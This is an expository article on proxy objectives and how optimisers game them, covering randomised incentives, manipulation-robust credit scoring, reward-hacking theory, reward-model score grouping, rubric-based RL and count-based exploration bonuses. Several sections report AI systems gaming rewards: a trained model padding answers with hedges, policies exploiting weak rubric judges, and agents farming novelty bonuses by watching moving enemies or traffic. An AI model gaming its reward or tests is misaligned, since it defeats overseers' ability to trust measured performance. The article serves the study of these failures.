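A designer could also keep the full weight but not reveal it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer's *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood similarly argued in 2004 for more randomness in how the National Health Service assessed hospitals, which were gaming its published indicators. American law schools also knew the formula for the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figure.

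Ederer and colleagues study a worker with two tasks who privately knows which one is easier, and an employer who needs both done. They show that if the employer announces fixed pay rates, no linear scheme gets both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even if workers can choose from a menu of schemes. They propose that the employer instead announce two pay schedules and pick one at random after the work is done.

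Suppose a hospital manager has ten units of effort to split between waiting times and infection control. If each unit earns 2 on either task, every split earns 20, and a manager who finds waiting times slightly easier will work only on those. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task pays 3 per unit and which pays 1. Putting all the effort into waiting times earns either 30 or 10, while an even split earns 20 for certain. The average is the same, so a manager who dislikes risk has a reason to split the effort more evenly, and that reason gets stronger as the gap between the two rates widens.

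Randomising has a cost, because the worker rarely balances the tasks perfectly. A manager who splits the effort six to four will earn 22 or 18 depending on the coin, and the employer has to make up for that risk with higher pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that for any randomised scheme there is a transparent one that produces the same total effort with less risk. They also prove that some transparent scheme is better overall in each of three situations:

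- the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier;
- the worker is not averse enough to risk to put effort into both tasks;
- the employer does not benefit enough from balance.

The second point applies to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It maximises average reward, so random weights give it the same incentive as weights fixed at their average.

Randomising is strictly better when the worker only slightly prefers one task. It is also strictly better when the worker is very averse to risk and luck has little effect on measured performance, or when luck affects both measures in much the same way. As these conditions approach their limits, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task each worker found easier.

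With the coin toss, everyone at least knows the odds. Complete secrecy lasts only until people work out the rule, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that a secret rule may seem to perform well and then fail suddenly. Secrecy also prevents people from finding out how an institution is judging them. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Employers can pay workers for bearing uncertainty, but loan applicants usually aren't compensated for it.

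### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a way of choosing weights that should hold up even after the weights are disclosed. They built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Nairobi used their phones, modelled on the apps that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits. In some weeks they offered no incentive, to record people's natural behaviour. In others they paid people a random rate to change one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, to measure how much a given payment changed each behaviour.

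The researchers then chose weights that would predict well *after* people had responded. For a single behaviour with natural level x, weight β and manipulation cost c, the method minimises the average of

[ outcome − α − β·(x + β/c) ]²

where α is a constant and β/c is the expected amount of gaming. Ordinary regression leaves out β/c. This is the committed rule again, extended to many behaviours with different costs, and the costs turned out to differ widely. A given payment shifted the number of texts about 17 times as far as the number of calls. A standard rule for guessing who had a high income gave 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and took off 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule reduced the amount for calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the amount for texts to 0.107.

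In the last phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. People were randomly assigned to face a standard or a robust rule, and to see the formula or not. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard rules by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of robust rules by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points).

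Keeping the rule secret also worked, at least for a while. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts than other people, but participants who had to guess the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. The experiment could not show how long this confusion lasts, because nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing the formula for the same outcome.

The robust rules may well have a smaller advantage elsewhere. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) explains that the researchers chose outcomes partly by whether the two kinds of rule differed enough, a criterion that was not in their original plan. This favours outcomes where gaming matters most. They also dropped some weeks from the main analysis because of server failures, although the robust rules still did better when they put back the weeks with usable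 data. Phone use was a poor guide to income to begin with, explaining only about 2 percent of the variation.

People's responses were also erratic. Even when participants could see the formula, they changed their calls and texts in the rewarded direction only on average, and by amounts too variable to distinguish from chance. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this noise to criticise the standard theory, in which stable solutions exist only if everyone responds perfectly strategically. The Kenyan robust rules did better than the standard ones despite the noise, but their weights still depend on an estimate of the average response, and a designer who gets that estimate wrong could set the weights badly.

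Few designers can run months of paid experiments to measure these costs. As a cheaper substitute, Björkegren and colleagues asked experts and online survey workers to predict how people would respond to payments. They calculated that using the survey answers would reduce the error of a disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, while using the measured costs would reduce it to $3.59. For a rule that guessed intelligence, the survey answers brought no improvement.

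## Choosing what the proxy sees and how finely it scores

The designer of a proxy chooses which features it includes and how many distinct scores it can give. A proxy can be coarse in either respect. A school report that grades only mathematics leaves out most of what pupils learn, while one that grades every subject as pass or fail gives a brilliant essay and an adequate one the same mark. Leaving out features tends to open gaps between the proxy and the true objective, but using fewer score levels can close some gaps, because a fine-grained score often reflects differences that have nothing to do with quality.

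### Leaving features out

Suppose a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask which simpler rewards the owner could safely give the robot.

The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores the kitchen but is still safe, because the owner never prefers a lower-scoring set of clean rooms to a higher-scoring one. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is unsafe. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

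A proxy can also include every room but get the values slightly wrong. If the owner values the rooms at [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, while the owner values them at 2.5 and 3. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that stays in.

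They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose a robot that always cleans the kitchen switches to cleaning just the attic, and only if a coin lands heads. Its average proxy score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the average number of clean rooms falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the optimiser can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards give two actions different relative weights, some change of policy will trade one action for the other in a proportion that raises one reward and lowers the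 other. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly deterministic policies, or only those that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

If a designer is choosing among a finite list of policies, such as ten finished models, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so it doesn't help a designer who cannot write the true reward down.

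Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is a very strict standard. A proxy fails it even if the only policies it undervalues are ones that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. The theorem shows that nearly every proxy is hackable, but they note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since an optimiser may never reach the policies that the proxy misjudges.

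### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes conditions under which an optimiser reaches states where the proxy and the designer's goal differ. In the paper's model, the designer values several attributes of the world, but the proxy counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better but uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum level.

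When the proxy score is as high as possible, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose no amount can fall below zero and the site starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the optimiser ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

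Their main theorem is that, under two assumptions, the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the proxy counts and however the optimiser works. The first assumption, which they call compactness, is roughly that pushing the world further in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

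In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the argument about floors but objects to the theorem built on it. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy always leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. Whether there is a loss depends on the floors, and the theorem guarantees one only if they are low enough. Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail there too.

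Neth replaces compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy leads to a worse state than doing nothing. For example, it holds for a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance if no number of extra papers could make up for all of them being insignificant. Unlike compactness, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not numerical values.

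A designer can therefore ask, for each feature the proxy leaves out, whether gains elsewhere could ever make up for losing it completely. The teacher who spent all ten hours on test practice had lost something that no amount of practice could replace. But the argument is about the end point of optimisation, and Neth concedes that it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes that the omitted features compete with the others for resources and that the optimiser can control them.

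Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The designer can require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that a gain on the proxy is a real gain. Or the designer can keep revising the proxy so it always counts the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. The second remedy works as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and does not move too far between revisions. They prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. The website would then trade well-being for revenue only until a little more of one was worth as much as a little more of the other.

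Neth replies that the designer used a proxy because some things were hard to measure, and both remedies require measuring them. Sometimes the designer could measure them but chose not to because of the cost. Under Neth's framework, measuring them is then worthwhile if it costs less than the difference between the best achievable value and the value at the proxy's maximum. For the website above, that difference is 5.9, so measuring all four attributes would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

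### When a score is too fine

A chatbot asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 could correctly answer Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, or Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gives Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly above Farah. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that reward models assign different scores to equally good answers. Training on these scores will reinforce those differences as readily as real differences in quality.

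They measure two properties of a reward model. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. Because exact ties are rare, both definitions treat scores within a tolerance ε of each other as equal:

D(ε) = P( score(a) > score(b) + ε, given that a is better than b )

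Spec(ε) = P( |score(a) − score(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good )

Standard benchmarks mostly test discriminative ability, and a model can do almost perfectly on that while its specificity is very low. Suppose answers fall into classes of equal quality, the average scores of neighbouring classes are 1 apart, and each score also contains noise spread evenly between −½ and +½. The classes then never overlap, so a better answer always scores higher. For two answers from neighbouring classes,

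D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2

and for two answers from the same class,

Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε)

At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 0.995 and specificity is only 0.19. A larger tolerance raises specificity but makes the designer ignore some real differences. For raw scores, the average of the two properties reaches its maximum of 5/6 at a tolerance of 2/3, where discriminative ability is 0.78 and specificity is 0.89.

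If there are only two classes and the designer puts a cut-off exactly between them, scoring everything above it as 1 and everything below as 0, both properties equal 1. The right place for the cut-off is hard to find. If it falls in the middle of a class, half of all pairs of equally good answers in that class get different scores. The average false difference between two answers in the class also rises from a third of a point to half a point.

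The cut-off is imperfect under more realistic noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the classes are four standard deviations apart, the best cut-off gives about 0.96 for both properties, compared with 0.99 and 0.22 for raw scores at a tolerance of 0.1. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two properties is always higher with the cut-off than without it, though the advantage approaches zero as the noise does.

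### Grouping scores in practice

A designer does not know where the classes are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt and score each one with the reward model.
2. Score each answer four more times, randomly switching off 2 percent of the network's units each time. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate σ of how uncertain the score is.
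3. For every pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. The calculation treats the difference as normally distributed around the observed gap, with variance σ₁² + σ₂².
4. Merge answers into groups, allowing a group only if that probability exceeds a chosen level p* for every pair in it.
5. Replace each answer's score with the rank of its group.

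They chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 hand-written prompts with known classes of answers. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. If the uncertainty in the Wimbledon scores is small, the method puts Djokovic in the top group with two women's doubles champions, who scored −1.7 and −8.2, and so removes a false difference of almost 7 points. But it also puts Farah and his doubles partner in the bottom group with Sock, because grouping cannot correct an order that the reward model got wrong.

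The researchers tested the method on a benchmark of prompts that have several right answers, treating all right answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. They set the tolerance at 10 percent of the spread of scores for each prompt because that value suited the raw scores best in most cases. The table gives percentages.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → grouped | Specificity, raw → grouped | Average, raw → grouped |
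|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 |

The average improved for all four models, but it weights both properties equally, and a designer may care more about one of them. GRM's average rose the most, even though its discriminative ability fell by 14 points. A stricter standard measure is the share of prompts where every right answer outscores every wrong one. By that measure, GRM fell from 83 to 35 percent and Skywork V1 from 99 to 75 percent. Splitting the scores at the median gave a lower average than grouping did for every model, with a discriminative ability of only about 67 percent.

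### What grouping did in training

In a controlled experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training pairs taught the reward model to favour answers that followed instructions correctly, but 10 or 20 percent taught it to favour hedging words such as "possibly" when two answers were equally correct. The researchers then trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the reward models' scores.

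With 20 percent hedging pairs, the model trained on raw scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Its answer to one riddle went from "most likely a Casino" to sentence after sentence containing "possibly". The model trained on grouped scores also hedged somewhat, but its accuracy held up.

They also tried *clipping*, which caps the most extreme 20 percent of scores. It worked well with 10 percent of hedging pairs but very badly with 20 percent. They suggest that once the hedging reward is large enough, clipping cuts into the reward for correct answers instead. A cap limits only how much an answer can gain from extreme scores, so hedging still raises an answer's score below the cap.

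The last experiment used the four existing reward models to train the same language model on a mixture of tasks. The researchers compared raw and grouped scores on three tests at two strengths of KL penalty (a term that discourages moving away from the base policy). Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties.

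These results are encouraging, but they come from one language model and one learning algorithm, with only three training runs per setting. One of the "level" results is an average mathematics score of 33.4 with grouping against 51.6 without. It counts as level because one of the three grouped runs collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. Some of the improvements are only smaller declines. With GRM and a weak penalty, the mathematics score fell from 47.2 before training to 45.9 with grouped scores and 39.5 with raw ones.

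### How coarse scores go wrong

Fewer score levels can slow learning. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one for beating the average of its batch. If every answer in a batch gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that batch. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in twenty and gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. About two-thirds of batches of eight will contain only failures. A finer score could reward the failures that came closest. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that slower learning could lower the best performance a model can reach.

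A fixed cut-off also directs effort to the cases just below it. If a school is paid for each pupil who scores at least 50, it gains more from raising a pupil's score from 48 to 50 than from raising another's from 20 to 40. The certificate that unqualified applicants could fake had the same problem, because an applicant just below the standard could get the full benefit by cheating slightly.

A cut-off can also reward caution when a bolder plan would be better on average. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and a safe plan is always worth 0.51. A bolder plan is worth 1 half the time and 0.49 otherwise, so its average value is 0.745. The cut-off still favours the safe plan, because it always passes while the bolder one passes only half the time. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example to show that replacing a smooth reward with a step can create a hackable proxy, even if the threshold is sensible.

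Ranking answers in groups within each batch avoids a fixed pass mark, so the model has no single threshold to target. But ranks ignore how far apart the groups are, so an answer much worse than the group above it is penalised no more than one that is slightly worse.

The most serious limitation of coarse scores is that they do not penalise a cheat that lands in the top class. A program that recognises the test inputs passes the tests and gets a 1, just as a working program does. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the error in a score is always less than half the distance between classes. That may be true of ordinary answers, but a successful exploit has a much larger error. In the hedging experiment, the designers gave correctness most of the weight.

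### Telling the best answers apart

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most important thing for a reward model is to rank the very best answers correctly. Grouping those answers together would lose the differences between them.

Their argument starts from the policy that gives the best trade-off between a high score and a small KL divergence from the base policy:

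new(y) is proportional to base(y) × exp( score(y) / β )

A smaller β makes the policy optimise harder. Because the weight grows exponentially with the score, training soon concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, and mistakes in scoring the rest hardly matter. The table applies the formula to three imaginary reward models. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the optimised policy beats one from the base policy.

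| Reward model | Win rate at a KL divergence of 0.65 nats | Win rate as optimisation gets very strong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.81 | 1 |
| Ranks the worse half of answers backwards | 0.79 | 1 |
| Ranks the better half of answers backwards | 0.63 | 0.5 |

A reward model that separates good answers from bad ones but ranks the good ones in reverse order is no better than having no reward model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model can score most answers wrongly and still do almost as well as a perfect one under moderate optimisation, provided it ranks the top 10 percent correctly.

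This doesn't rule out coarse scores, because a tie does less harm than a reversed ranking. If the reward model gave the whole better half of answers the same score, very strong optimisation would produce an average answer from that half, with a win rate of 0.75. That is lower than the win rate from ranking that half correctly (1) but higher than from ranking it in reverse (0.5). Giving the top answers the same score therefore lowers the win rate only if the reward model can rank them better than chance.

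The two papers also make opposite assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that quality varies continuously and that equally good answers always get equal scores, which rules out the false differences that grouping is meant to remove. Viswanathan and colleagues leave out fine distinctions at the top by assuming a limited number of quality classes. This suits a question about Wimbledon winners better than a request for medical advice, where one excellent answer may include a vital step that another lacks.

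Zhang and colleagues tested their idea with *rubrics*. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model acting as judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One way to refine a rubric is to take the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, ask a language model what distinguishes them, and add the difference as a new criterion. In one case, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the rubric included a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

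The original rubrics agreed with the final judge on 40 percent of pairs of strong answers and 66 percent of pairs of weaker ones, counting ties as errors. Refining them with four pairs of great answers raised these figures to 49 and 69 percent. In the health tests, training on rubrics refined with a more varied set of great answers raised the win rate against a stronger model from 22 to 34 percent. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, but the score also rose from 0.30 to 0.35 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria were written by experts.

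Each new criterion adds both a feature and a score level, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The old rubric left out urgent imaging, and scoring its criteria out of ten instead of yes or no would not have added it. The results are therefore compatible with grouping, since a designer can add important distinctions while removing unimportant ones.

### Gaps in rubrics

Rubrics are a good test of both kinds of coarseness because they cover many features but score each one only as yes or no. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

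With a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini), that share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Yes-or-no scoring gave no protection, because an answer the judge wrongly accepted got full marks for the criterion.

The judges made three kinds of mistake at similar rates. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer had not stated, or accepted a loose match to the topic. The most common single mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that contained only one of two required elements. Zhang and colleagues told their rubric writer to split any criterion that joins two requirements with "and", which would remove many opportunities for this mistake. Neither paper tests how much this helps.

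A better judge did not make up for qualities missing from the rubric. Judges with the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges without it rated the original higher. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to the many criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something. A longer answer with more claims meets more of these criteria, and no criterion in their data subtracted points. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict the same pattern for qualities that a proxy leaves out.

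*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in a rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one that revises the criteria and their weights during training in response to the model's errors, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Both methods depend on a person or a system noticing what is missing from the rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric fixed but ignore a random part of it at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if three criteria cover much the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

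As with the randomised pay schemes, randomising which criteria count should not change the incentives of an algorithm that maximises average reward. Yang and colleagues also find that, on average, dropout pushes the model in the same direction as the full rubric. They suggest that dropout helps by adding noise to lessons that depend on a single criterion, but describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

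Dropping criteria helped to a limited extent. For the largest model, dropping about half of them raised a stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones. The best score during training hardly changed. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped.

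## Rewarding novelty by counting visits

A learning algorithm can reinforce only behaviour that has earned a reward, so even a perfectly accurate reward is useless if the algorithm never reaches it. Researchers call a reward *sparse* when most behaviour earns nothing. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for leaving a building, which takes 20 correct turns in a row, each chosen from four directions. A robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

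The standard test case is Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and points are rare. Until 2016, most learning programs had average scores close to zero and never reached most of the rooms.

Designers therefore often add a *novelty bonus*, which is extra reward for reaching states the agent has seldom visited. The *agent* is the program choosing the actions, and a *state* is the situation it is in. The agent will optimise the bonus like any other target, raising it in whatever way is easiest.

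### Why a count stands in for learning

The usual bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit:

bonus(s) = β / √n(s)

The designer chooses the constant β. If β is 1, the first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A hundred visits to one state earn about 18.6 in total, while one visit to each of a hundred new states earns 100. With the sign reversed, a similar term can penalise unfamiliar behaviour instead.

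The bonus shrinks as 1/√n because the agent's uncertainty about a state's reward does. If the reward is random with standard deviation σ, the average of n samples typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n. In problems small enough to count every state and action, there is a proven limit on how far an agent using this bonus falls short of the best policy. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

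The designer wants to reward learning, and the count is a proxy for how much is left to learn. Bellemare and colleagues make the connection precise using *information gain*, the KL divergence between a model's beliefs after seeing a state and its beliefs before. They prove that, for a suitable model, the information gain from a visit is at most one over the model's version of the count. Because this is only an upper limit, a high count means the model has little left to learn from a state, but a low count doesn't guarantee that it has anything to learn.

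### Counting states that never repeat

Exact counts are no use in most video games because the same screen hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues replace them with *pseudo-counts*, which they calculate from a density model, a program that estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far. Let p be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and p′ its probability just after. If the screen had appeared N times in n steps, an ordinary count would give p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

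N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If seeing a screen once raises the probability the model assigns it from 0.10 to 0.11, the screen's pseudo-count is 8.9. If the probability rises to 0.19 instead, the pseudo-count is only 0.9, because the model had more to learn.

In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the pseudo-count was almost zero the first time the chicken reached the far side. It rose with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

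The density model determines which screens count as similar, and Bellemare and colleagues left open how to choose it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examines how much a better density model improves exploration.

*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler method called *hashing*. The program calculates k random weighted sums of the pixels and keeps only the sign of each. Similar screens tend to produce the same code of k signs, and the agent counts codes instead of screens. A longer code separates screens more finely. The table gives average game scores for different code lengths.

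| Game | No bonus | 16 signs | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

In Frostbite, codes of 512 signs captured trivial details of the image, so every state looked new and equally worth exploring. The same length gave the best result in Venture, so no single length suits every game.

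The size of the bonus also affects the score. In a version of Frostbite where the agent reads the console's memory instead of the screen, the average score was 397 without a bonus, 7,849 with β at 0.2 and 374 with β at 1.6. Tang and colleagues explain that a large bonus overwhelms the game's own reward. Finer codes keep counts low and bonuses high, which has the same effect, so the researchers reduced β as they lengthened the code.

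The learning algorithm also affects the result. Two agents with the same pseudo-count bonus averaged 3,439 and 142 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the better agent's ability to learn repeatedly from old experience, which helps when rewards are extremely rare.

### Which differences should count

Suppose a game has 10,000 positions spread evenly over 25 rooms, and a display shows a random number from 0 to 255. The game then has 10,000 × 256 = 2.56 million exact states. If the agent's first 10,000 steps land on these states uniformly at random, about 9,980 of them reach a state it has never seen. If the agent counts by room instead, each room has about 400 visits and, with β at 1, the bonus has fallen to 0.05. Counting by position also ignores the display, but still distinguishes between places within a room.

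The choice matters most when the agent has explored only part of the game. Suppose it has spent all 10,000 steps in five of the rooms, covering them evenly. The table shows the reward it would get for its next step.

| What the agent counts | Possible values | Another step in a familiar room | First step into a new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact screens | 2,560,000 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Positions | 10,000 | 0.41 | 1 |
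| Rooms | 25 | 0.02 | 1 |

An agent that counts visits to exact screens gets almost no extra reward for leaving familiar rooms. If it counts visits to rooms instead, it gets a large reward for entering a new room but nothing extra for searching the corners, where there might be a key. Counting visits to positions rewards it for both entering new rooms and searching them.

Counting positions alone also leaves out whether the agent has the key. Once the agent has picked it up, it must return to a locked door through places it has already visited, so the trip earns little. If the count also records whether the agent is carrying the key, there are 20,000 possible values and the whole trip back is new. A count that ignores the key groups together situations with very different prospects. Including the display causes the opposite problem, because the count then treats equivalent situations as different.

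Tang and colleagues hand-picked features of this kind for Montezuma's Revenge: the room number, the agent's position on a coarse grid, and the state of the doors, keys and hazards. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average score was only 1,672. The agent could keep seeing new states by watching the enemies move from a distance, so it neglected the other rooms. Replacing the enemies' positions with random numbers raised the score to 3,112, which surprised the researchers, and leaving the enemies out raised it to 5,661.

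A player has to know where the enemies are to avoid them, so a feature can be essential for choosing actions and still be harmful in the count. Removing it from the count doesn't make the agent play worse, because the policy still receives it as input.

Hand-picking features requires someone who understands the game. In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin and colleagues (2017) instead take the features the agent already uses to estimate *value*, the total reward it can expect from a state onwards. They argue that two states are similar in the relevant sense only if they share features that determine their value.

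Their method estimates a state's probability by estimating how common each of its feature values has been and multiplying the results. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features and the agent has seen only the combination no–yes–no, three times. A state with yes–yes–no gets a probability of about 0.1, and one with yes–no–yes gets about 0.002. The agent has seen neither state, but the second earns a larger bonus because it shares no feature values with what the agent has seen.

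Martin and colleagues compared this bonus with occasional random actions, using the same learning algorithm and features. The average score rose from 400 to 2,745 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 0 to 1,169 in Venture. In Freeway it fell from 29.9 to 0. Many of the Freeway features described the traffic, and the agent stood still, collecting bonuses for new arrangements of cars. With β reduced from 0.05 to 0.035, the bonus beat random exploration, although the researchers ran only two trials of this game. Features can therefore support a good estimate of value even when many of them are irrelevant to the best policy.

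### Counting over a lifetime or within an episode

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Some games generate a new map for every episode, so a designer has to decide whether a place that looked familiar on an old map should count as familiar on a new one. A *global* count covers the agent's whole training, while an *episodic* count resets to zero at the start of each episode.

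*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined three algorithms for games with changing maps: RIDE, AGAC and NovelD. Each combined a count of visits within the current episode, which the algorithm's designers had presented as a minor addition, with a more elaborate measure of novelty. When the researchers removed the count, all three algorithms failed to learn.

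Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) then compared the two kinds of count in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. Their global bonus was 1/√n, and their episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. They also tried multiplying the two bonuses. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, where a perfect score is close to 1. Without a bonus, agents scored about 0 on every task.

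| Task | What the agent counts | Number of maps | Global | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with lava walls | Positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 | |
| Rooms with lava walls | Positions | 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | |
| Rooms with lava walls | Positions | New every time | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Rooms with lava walls | Messages | New every time | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Key and locked door | Messages | New every time | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
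| Branching corridors | Positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

With global position counts, the agent uses up the bonus for a spot on one map and then has no reason to go there on another map, where the same spot may hold the goal. Global counts can instead track messages, which are short texts from the game, such as a notice that a door opens. Opening a door means progress on every map, so what the agent learns on one map helps on others. On the maps that never repeated, counting messages instead of positions raised the result of the global count from 0.00 to 0.99.

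The corridors pose the opposite problem. If an episode is just long enough to explore one corridor, every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, and the agent can go down the same dead end forever. A global count gradually reduces the bonus in that corridor, which makes the others more attractive.

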